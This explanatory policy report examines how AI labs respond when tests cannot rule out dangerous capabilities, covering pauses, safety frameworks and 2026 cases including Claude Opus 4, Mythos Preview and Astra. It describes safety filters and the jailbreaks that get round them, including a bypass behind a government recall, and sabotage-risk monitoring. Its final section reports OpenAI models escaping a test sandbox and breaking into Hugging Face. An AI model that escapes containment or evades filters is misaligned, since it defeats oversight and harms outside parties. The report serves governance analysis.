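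Gan's model has only one lab and assumes that more computing power for safety research reliably reduces the danger. The result is still a reason to ask what a lab will do during a delay before asking how long the delay should be. Anthropic delayed to try to reduce the harm its next model could do, not to wait for a test result, so the justification for the delay would have to come mainly from better protection and very little from what the company learns by waiting.

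### Agreeing to wait together

If labs release too early because they fear rivals, an agreement among them could help. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose that when a developer's model fails a set of dangerous-capability evaluations, that developer pauses its work. The other developers learn of the result directly, through a public announcement or from a third party, and pause related work too. The companies resume once the capability has been analysed, safeguards are in place and they meet agreed safety thresholds.

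During the pause, developers would stop training and deploying the model and any similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and hold back related research papers. They can't restrict access to a model once they have published its weights, so Alaga and Schuett say participants shouldn't publish the weights of frontier models at all.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any of their models fails, or obey a law that requires them to pause. In our example, public pressure alone might not make a lab 81% sure that its rivals will pause. A shared auditor could give labs more assurance, since it would see every member's results. A law with penalties could also work when the labs must share the market and each would rather publish alone.

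The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party could ease some of these concerns by passing on the warnings, so the companies wouldn't have to deal with each other directly.

The scheme is less suited to an unclear result. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold for a pause because stopping several companies is so disruptive, but they also want to avoid missing dangerous models, and they leave open how to balance the two. The imperfect test in our example flagged more harmless models than dangerous ones. If each flag stopped five companies instead of one, false alarms would do the industry far more harm, and members would soon be tempted to leave. A "cannot rule out" finding might instead trigger a smaller response, such as a shared delay in publishing weights while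 the companies run a better test.

One lab could also pause first. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues for a pause that ends if other companies don't follow. During the pause, the lab would move its researchers to alignment and product work instead of firing them. This would limit what the lab can lose, and its rivals would know it is willing to wait. Irving concedes that companies may find it hard to commit to this, because they would have to use ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing to decide whether to resume.

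In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, called for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Quartz reported that they thought one company pausing alone would mostly change who was in front. They said a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. They warned that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". They published this in the same week that Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock market listing, when the company had much to lose from stopping alone.

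We can estimate the value of such checks. Suppose a rival has a 19% chance of publishing. At that probability, waiting and publishing are each worth 5 to our lab. If the lab could learn the rival's plans in time to respond, it would wait when the rival planned to hold back and publish otherwise. Its expected value would then be 0.81 × 8.5 + 0.19 × 5, or about 7.8. The lab should therefore be willing to give up as much as 2.8 for reliable information about its rival, more than half the value of its own release.

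Researchers have proposed several things labs could check. Larsen and Dean want companies to disclose regularly how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor to verify the figures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise to stay within these limits until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but think other proposals are better, because a company could game the measure and it would miss any progress after pretraining.

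### Preparing governments to act

A government could enforce a shared pause, but it may not know enough to use that power well. Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate competently if it becomes necessary, an approach they call radical optionality. They think transformative AI could arrive within ten years and that nobody knows what it will be like. A capable regulator takes years to build, so a government that waits for clear evidence before it starts building one will probably be too late.

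The reasoning about options also applies to the government's own choices. Detailed rules are hard to reverse, because regulation tends to persist even when it works badly, whereas expertise and access to information are useful in almost any future. Bullock (2026) gives examples of measures that build them, such as whistleblower protections, reporting requirements and reforms to how governments hire and contract AI specialists. Winter and Bullock say governments should spend almost without limit on such measures, as long as the measures don't noticeably slow innovation. They argue that the stakes justify a programme's cost even if it has only a 5% chance of helping.

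Bullock acknowledges that the proposal has critics on both sides. People who already think that AI needs strict controls will find it too weak. Libertarians may worry that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them, and Bullock can't rule this out. It is also unclear when a government should stop preparing and act. A regulator would face the same unclear tests as the labs, and it could keep waiting for better evidence until the harm was irreversible.

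Still, a better-prepared government could make it easier for labs to wait. If it could verify that every leading developer was holding back, a cautious lab would have less reason to fear being overtaken. The government might also intervene more precisely than the US government did with Fable 5 in June 2026. But Winter and Bullock expect this capacity to take years to build, and a lab with an unclear test result usually has only days or weeks to decide.

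## How do published safety frameworks turn early signals into action?

A lab with only days to decide will mostly follow rules it wrote months earlier. Those rules are in its safety framework, a published policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards and decisions. These policies rarely mention option value, but a lab writing one faces the same questions about how much evidence should make it act and how drastic its first step should be.

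Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and sets four thresholds. One covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. The other two cover AI systems that could sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors, and AI that dramatically speeds up research.

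OpenAI splits its rules between two documents. The *Preparedness Framework*, updated to its second version in April 2025, defines the High and Critical thresholds. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties and deals more directly with unclear results. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

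OpenAI has a cybersecurity threshold and Anthropic doesn't, so a finding like the one about Astra would not by itself meet any of Anthropic's four thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but doesn't think it is a good enough reason in practice.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
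|---|---|---|---|
| What trips the trigger? | Judgement on all the evidence; for AI research, an observed or expected doubling of the pace | Test scores set in advance, then judgement; the company has also counted "unable to rule out" as crossing | A warning score, then a closer assessment |
| Is there an early alert or margin? | No fixed margin | Work on safeguards starts when a model looks likely to cross; margins of unstated size | Yes, an alert threshold below the dangerous level |
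| What follows in development? | For AI research: security projects, logging, alignment checks | High: security controls. Critical: a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards | A response plan, with security matched to the level |
| What follows in release? | For weapons: filters, access controls and monitoring | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | No general release until a governance body accepts the safety case |
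| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them | Internal governance bodies |
| What allows a step back down? | No general test | Further testing before the company decides that a model has crossed; no test for lowering its level later | An assessment that the model is still short of the level |

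All three companies leave the decision to their own people. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk report if a covered model has passed the AI-research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important evidence. The reviewer publishes an opinion but has no veto.

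### Early alerts and safety margins

Safeguards take time to build, so a lab that first learns of a danger when a model crosses the threshold must either stop or continue without them. With a few months' warning, the lab can build filters and secure the weights while training continues, which may let it avoid an expensive halt. If the warning proves false, the lab has lost only some engineers' time.

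Google DeepMind has the clearest version of this design. It regularly runs early warning tests and sets a score on them, called an alert threshold, that triggers a closer assessment and a plan for responding. Reaching the threshold doesn't establish that the model is dangerous.

The margin a lab needs depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a lab tests every three months and needs another three to build its filters. A model might pass the warning score just after one round of tests, so the lab could take three months to notice and six to be ready. The warning score should therefore be at least six months of progress short of the threshold. If progress then doubles in speed, the model could reach the threshold in three months, by the time the next tests show that it has passed the warning score.

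Anthropic's 2023 policy set its margin as a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. The company dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and had relied on rough predictions instead. In the same update, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent deadlines were getting in the way of better tests. That was a sensible reason, but a longer interval calls for a wider margin, and the policy no longer specified the margin's size.

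Anthropic replaced the buffer with a promise to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. The current version of its framework has no buffer either. For AI research, it says only that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

The 2024 update did create one early alert. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would automatically trigger stricter standards. Anthropic decided that the level of ability it had chosen didn't justify those standards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, the company would run more tests and speed up its work on safeguards. This is a good use of a weak signal, because extra tests and early preparation are easy to stop if the worry turns out to be wrong.

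OpenAI begins work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even if it hasn't formally decided that the model has crossed it. It runs quick automated tests on every covered model and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders from different departments, can then ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory trial or an outside assessment. Such evidence can take many months to gather, as the Massachusetts biology trial showed, so the group may have to make a recommendation without it.

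### Who has to prove what

A lab also needs to decide what to assume when its tests remain unclear. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. This lets a lab act before it has proof of danger, because a model gets the stricter safeguards unless the lab can show that the model doesn't need them.

In our example, only 44% of the models that the imperfect test flagged were dangerous. A lab that held back a model only when danger was more likely than not would publish the weights of every model, flagged or clear. The test would never change its decision, and waiting would be worth 2.5. For a lab that held back any model it couldn't clear, waiting would be worth the full 6.2.

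The second lab would also hold back one in five harmless models. It can accept so many false alarms partly because it can release those models later if better evidence shows they are harmless. Without a way to lift the restriction, a precaution that looked temporary would permanently forfeit the value of those models.

OpenAI presents this standard as an example of what it has done "out of an abundance of caution", but doesn't promise to do the same every time. A future Safety Advisory Group could weigh all the evidence after a similar result and recommend treating the model as below the threshold, without breaking any rule in either document.

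Under Anthropic's policy, once AI systems pass a threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that the systems won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. While the risk of sabotage by the systems is merely plausible, the developer can make a fairly simple argument based on what the systems can't do. As that risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably need evidence from monitoring, limits on what the systems can access, and tests of whether they tend to deceive people.

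This threshold is unusual because irreversibility is part of its definition. It covers sabotage that would leave the world "irreversibly and substantially" more likely to suffer a later catastrophe, and Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed. If a lab finds out that a model corrupted its successor's training, it can train the successor again, but it can't repair damage it doesn't know about. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) therefore assesses reversible and irreversible threats from internal use separately.

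The weakness of a rule based on arguments is that someone has to judge whether an argument is strong. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and would like outside bodies to make these judgements eventually.

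Most of the "strong argument" standard is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow it alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a firmer commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. The company's own plans are still quite specific for known biological and chemical weapons, where it expects to meet the industry standard continuously.

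A lab can also follow the requirements that apply above a threshold without concluding that its model has crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the AI-research threshold it used at the time, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, similar to what its policy would have required above the threshold. This approach works well when the requirement is a report, but a lab would find it much harder to volunteer for a halt.

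### Matching the response to the evidence

OpenAI's two tiers mostly measure how bad a capability would be. A High model significantly increases existing risks, such as terrorism with known pathogens. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat, such as a dangerous new pathogen. If a model is Critical, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

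A rule that accounted for reversibility would also depend on the strength of the evidence. A lab with a weak signal of a very dangerous ability could immediately take steps that it can undo, such as restricting access, and save an expensive halt for stronger evidence. The *Preparedness Framework* partly follows this approach. OpenAI says models that it forecasts will reach Critical need "extreme caution" and additional safeguards during development, and it asks its safety group to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. But the framework doesn't specify which measures suit which strength of evidence.

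The evidence a lab needs should also depend on how it plans to release the model. In our example, a 15% probability of danger was too high for publishing the weights but low enough for a release that the lab could fully recall. OpenAI partly recognises this difference. It treats publishing an existing model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and says its tests should then allow for people retraining the model. But its High threshold stays the same however it releases the model.

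OpenAI considers irreversibility when deciding which dangers to track. One of its five criteria is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it immediately or that there would be no feasible way to remedy it. When OpenAI made AI self-improvement a tracked category in 2025, it described a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI progress as potentially irremediable.

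### A trigger based on a forecast

Under its AI-research threshold, Anthropic can act on what it expects to happen. The threshold is reached if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also reached by a dramatic acceleration, which requires the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal pace. For the normal pace, Anthropic uses both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

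Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

The company must also find it plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that continuing the trend would bring even more acceleration. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from April, required only that this "could" happen, and did not include the comparison with the fastest past pace. The July changes therefore made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", and clarified that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

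On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. In October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened once. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had also said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the announcement, which was about the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

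The case for using forecasts is that the usual measurements arrive late. A new model's scores show that progress has sped up only after the lab has done the faster research that produced the model. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how late. AI progress comes from more computing power and better methods, and in Anthropic's example each contributes a factor of three a year. If computing power grows no faster, reaching 81-fold growth in a year takes a 27-fold improvement in methods, which is normally three years' worth (3 × 3 × 3).

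Improving methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in researchers' work × increase in computing power for experiments)

With no extra computing power, improving methods three times as fast requires researchers to work nine times as fast. Cotra allows for methods improving 2 to 3 times as fast, which requires researchers to work about 4 to 9 times as fast, and raises the estimate to roughly 10 because new ideas get harder to find. This estimate is very uncertain, but close to the roughly 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. If it is even roughly right, the way a lab's researchers work will already have changed almost completely by the time the lab sees overall progress double.

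A forecast should therefore give a lab more warning than a measurement, but it's not clear that Anthropic's did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared five days before the announcement and estimated that the company's models were already improving about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

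In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's August report, just short of the required 2, and most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. With figures this close, Anthropic could reasonably have decided either way in the summer. But a company whose trigger uses the word "expect" should probably act before the measured speed-up reaches 1.97.

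Outsiders also can't check a forecast the way they can check a test. METR saw a great deal of private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. The filing leaves out which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects and when.

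The consequences of reaching the threshold suit uncertain evidence. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, regular assessments of its models' behaviour, externally reviewed risk reports, and central logs of all its critical development work, which AI systems will check for problems. It doesn't have to stop training when it reaches the threshold. If the forecast is wrong, the company will have spent money and staff time on protections it may want anyway.

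These measures also take time to prepare, so it helps to start early. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its own filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reached the goal on 6 October with an automated system, about a month before it announced that it had met the threshold.

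OpenAI chose a later trigger with a harsher consequence, a halt to development. Its Critical threshold for self-improvement has a leading indicator, an AI research scientist better than any human, and a lagging one, a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If OpenAI relied on the lagging indicator, three months at that speed would bring 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before it had to halt. Demanding strong evidence for a halt is reasonable, but the lab needs milder measures in the meantime. OpenAI's High threshold partly meets this need by requiring stronger security once AI is as useful as giving every researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant.

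### What the law requires

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers mostly require large developers to have such frameworks and let them set the levels themselves. Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | Thresholds | Safety margin | Reporting |
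|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers publish how they define and assess their own | None required | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | None required | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached | Required, but the developer chooses the size | A report on each model; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

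SB 53 defines incidents as events such as injuries caused by stolen weights or by a loss of control, so a "cannot rule out" finding does not by itself count as one. A developer might still report the finding to California in its summaries of internal risks. The state can also fine large developers for breaking their own published frameworks, which gives companies some reason to promise less or more vaguely.

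The EU Code sets the most demanding standard for developers with unclear test results. Its safety margins must allow for weaknesses in the tests and for abilities that people may discover later. A developer may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. If the risk is too high, possible responses include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Code also calls for developers to estimate when they will reach the next risk tier.

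OpenAI's description of how it complies shows how much discretion the Code leaves companies. OpenAI says it uses "appropriate safety margins" but gives no sizes. It sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, while its tier for harmful manipulation remains exploratory. It considers every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and sooner if it has reason to think the case for a model's safety no longer holds.

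The law also covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's own policy does. For legal purposes, OpenAI considers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* covers risks of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could therefore need attention under the law without reaching the level at which the company's voluntary rules become strict.

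### The cost of going back

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires its decision makers to estimate how hard it would be to undo a model's release, although both companies have had to reverse one. Anthropic must explain in its risk reports why the benefits of its models justify the risks. It could include this estimate there, but its policy doesn't require the company to assess how quickly it could withdraw a model, how much harm would continue afterwards or who might obstruct the withdrawal. The lab in our example needed an estimate of the harm that would continue after a recall to choose between releasing and waiting.

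The rules for lifting a precaution are less detailed than the rules for imposing one. For models that could help with known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections that are "equally or more robust" over time. This stops the company from quietly weakening them under commercial pressure, but it could also make it hard to relax a filter that blocks too many legitimate researchers. The policy allows other safeguards to change if Anthropic reports the noteworthy changes and tries hard not to increase the risk significantly, but it doesn't specify what evidence would justify a change.

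OpenAI's safety group can decide that a model is below a threshold, but the framework has no procedure for a model already classed as High that the company later has reason to think is harmless. OpenAI must document the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. This is useful because it makes the company think in advance about what would make it pull back. However, OpenAI does not have to document what result would let it remove a restriction.

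The rules for ending a halt are not much clearer. OpenAI's halt on a Critical model lasts until the company has specified good enough safeguards, so it can end without anyone learning more about the model. If Anthropic delays a model because the company is well ahead of its competitors, it can resume once it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or once it no longer has a significant lead. In the second case, the danger may be as great as before when work restarts. Anthropic can also pause for reasons that its thresholds don't cover. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up.

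Forecasts make this harder. If the acceleration Anthropic expects doesn't happen, its policy doesn't specify when the forecast expires or whether the company would then be back below the threshold. The company may address some of this in its next proposals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a policy framework on how fast AI development should go, separate from its safeguards for particular models.

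Anthropic and OpenAI already have regular occasions to reconsider a restriction, since Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and OpenAI reviews its model reports every six months. But OpenAI doesn't consider an update necessary if a model's abilities haven't changed, and the abilities of a harmless model restricted by mistake may well stay the same. The company would be more likely to discover the mistake if, when imposing the restriction, it set a review date and named the test result that would end the restriction.

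## What have labs done when they could not rule out a dangerous capability?

Anthropic could have set a review date in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under protections that the model might not have needed. It named the finding that would let it remove them but set no deadline for reaching a finding. OpenAI had a similar doubt about Astra in August 2026 and resolved it in less than a month. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public when it knew how good the model was at hacking but was unsure how much harm would follow.

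### Claude Opus 4: protections that might not have been needed

In 2025 Anthropic grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and all its models before Opus 4 were at the baseline, ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained at the launch that a model also needed stricter protections if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic called its decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 a "precautionary, provisional action", but this rule made the decision slightly less voluntary than the phrase suggests.

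Anthropic had started preparing before it finished testing Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had improved on tasks that stand in for making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected later models to approach the threshold soon. Anthropic's report on the protections says that it then decided to apply ASL-3 to its next top model even if it had not determined that the model needed it. It wanted the protections ready in time and expected to need some practice with them. This was a good use of an early warning, because Anthropic could launch Opus 4 with working filters instead of delaying it while engineers built them.

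Some of Opus 4's test results were worrying. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that the model was better than Sonnet 3.7 at tasks about acquiring a virus and at using tools. Several outside experts whom Anthropic had asked to elicit dangerous help from the model reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that in the trial where people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a bioweapon, those with Opus 4 scored much higher and had substantially fewer critical failures in their plans than those with only the internet.

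Other results were more reassuring. The Stack quotes Anthropic as finding that Opus 4 still made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors". It was also no better than Sonnet 3.7 at short computational biology tasks. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and found no sign that Claude helped them. But that result was hard to interpret because everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without AI. If novices can already manage basic laboratory work, a lack of hands-on skill is a weaker safeguard than many experts had assumed.

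Anthropic erred on the side of caution in reporting the scores. It tested several versions of the model from different stages of training, including some without safety training, and gave its decision makers all the scores, so a worrying result from any one version could count. This makes false alarms more likely, but the company could loosen a filter later. Anthropic concluded that it could not clearly rule out the need for ASL-3, but it did rule out the next level, ASL-4. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released with Opus 4, stayed at ASL-2.

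### What ASL-3 involved

The main new protection was a set of filters called constitutional classifiers. These are separate language models that read what a user sends and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless conversations. Someone making a weapon would need to ask a long series of questions, so the filters mainly target "universal jailbreaks", tricks that reliably get past a model's safeguards, rather than trying to hide every dangerous fact.

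Anthropic expected people to find some of these tricks. It paid outsiders to report them, hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for them, and planned to strengthen the filters within days or weeks of each discovery. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions from the filters. The filters blocked all the harmful answers when Anthropic reran the biology questions from its safety tests. Outside testers still found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company says it fixed.

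The other half of ASL-3 protected the weights from theft. Anthropic had more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It also began to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Because the weights are so large, the company hopes this limit will eventually make copying them slow enough that it would notice and stop a theft.

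A lab would gain more by lifting the filters than by lifting the security controls. If Opus 4 had turned out to be harmless, removing the filters would have saved what Anthropic called a moderate amount of extra computing and spared legitimate researchers some blocked questions. Anthropic would have had little reason to remove the security controls, which also protect the model from competitors and will be needed for more capable models.

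### A question that Anthropic did not settle

Anthropic kept testing, but it doesn't seem to have announced whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold or to have lowered the protections. In September 2025 it still described the protections as a precaution, and by then they also covered the updated Opus 4.1. Anthropic was waiting for a larger laboratory study, almost certainly the Massachusetts trial, which it was co-sponsoring through the Frontier Model Forum.

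That trial could not have settled the question about Opus 4. Participants could switch freely between models from three companies, and Hong and colleagues did not estimate each model's effect separately. They also provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The results on usefulness were mixed. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of those without.

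Anthropic would also have gained very little by lifting the protections on Opus 4 based on such a weak result. By the time the result came out in February 2026, the company had newer models to worry about. The protections therefore stayed in place after the doubt that had justified them was gone.

### Mythos Preview: a proven ability with uncertain consequences

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. The evidence of danger was much more direct than for Opus 4. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of an experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser that had since been fixed. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181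 working attacks. Mythos Preview also found new flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

Researchers can safely run a hacking test like this on an isolated copy of real software. A successful attack shows that the model can do nearly the same thing outside the test, but no equivalent test exists for biology.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its hacking ability came from general training in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic's safety policy had no threshold for hacking, so the company restricted access based on its judgement of the overall risk. In *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of the system card says Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under its February 2026 policy, which puts less weight on establishing whether a model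 has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic was unsure how much harm the model would do. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, so the harm depended on how quickly defenders could repair their software and how soon attackers would get a similar model. Anthropic expected the ability to spread before long, possibly to less careful developers, so holding the model back could give defenders only a temporary lead.

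### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

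Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought the caution was justified. Maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had recently seen AI-generated bug reports change from mostly junk to mostly real. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* was more sceptical. It compared the announcement to OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold its text generator GPT-2, and found "elements of a publicity stunt" in it. Anthropic also had less to lose by waiting while its model outperformed its competitors'. These doubts are a reason to look at what the restriction achieved, though they don't show that it was a mistake.

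On 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its figures for the flaws it rated high or critical show where the work slowed down.

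| Serious flaws in open-source software by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

Most of the flaws that people checked were real, but maintainers had patched only 14% of those Anthropic had reported. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found this "weird", disputed that the model was better than others at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic says it will publish more later, because describing flaws before users have installed the fixes would help attackers. Both points are reasonable, but for now outsiders can't check most of the results.

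Anthropic gave several reasons for the small number of patches. It was still early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Others were overwhelmed, and a few asked the company to send reports more slowly. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that presumably counts only flaws already patched, so the figure will probably rise as slower patches are finished.

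Companies fixed their own software much faster. In three weeks, businesses used the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws through a new security product. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, who have to understand each report, write a fix and release it. How much a longer period of restricted access helps these projects depends on how fast their maintainers can work. A lab could reduce harm more by paying for maintainers' time than by holding back the restricted model for another month.

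Anthropic's scan also created a new, temporary risk. The company had confirmed another 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported. The list would be very useful to an attacker who stole it, and the company can't undo the discovery of the flaws.

### How Anthropic widened access

In April Anthropic planned to try new filters on a less dangerous Opus model before using them on a model like Mythos Preview. By May its public models had some filters against hacking, and it had started letting verified security professionals work without some of them. But in the 22 May update it wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards for a general release of a model like Mythos Preview.

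Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public 18 days later. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a safer version of Mythos, and quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, as calling the release "deliberately more conservative". Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners.

Anthropic ended the restriction because it had built better filters. It did not announce that defenders had caught up, and many of the open-source flaws on its list were probably still unpatched. Three days after the release, the US government recalled both models over a way around the filters. The recall was only weak evidence that the release had been premature, because less capable models could identify the same flaws. In late July, with access restored, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still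 described Fable 5 as the company's most capable model for general use.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was already slowing down when it got its unclear result about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, some OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later.

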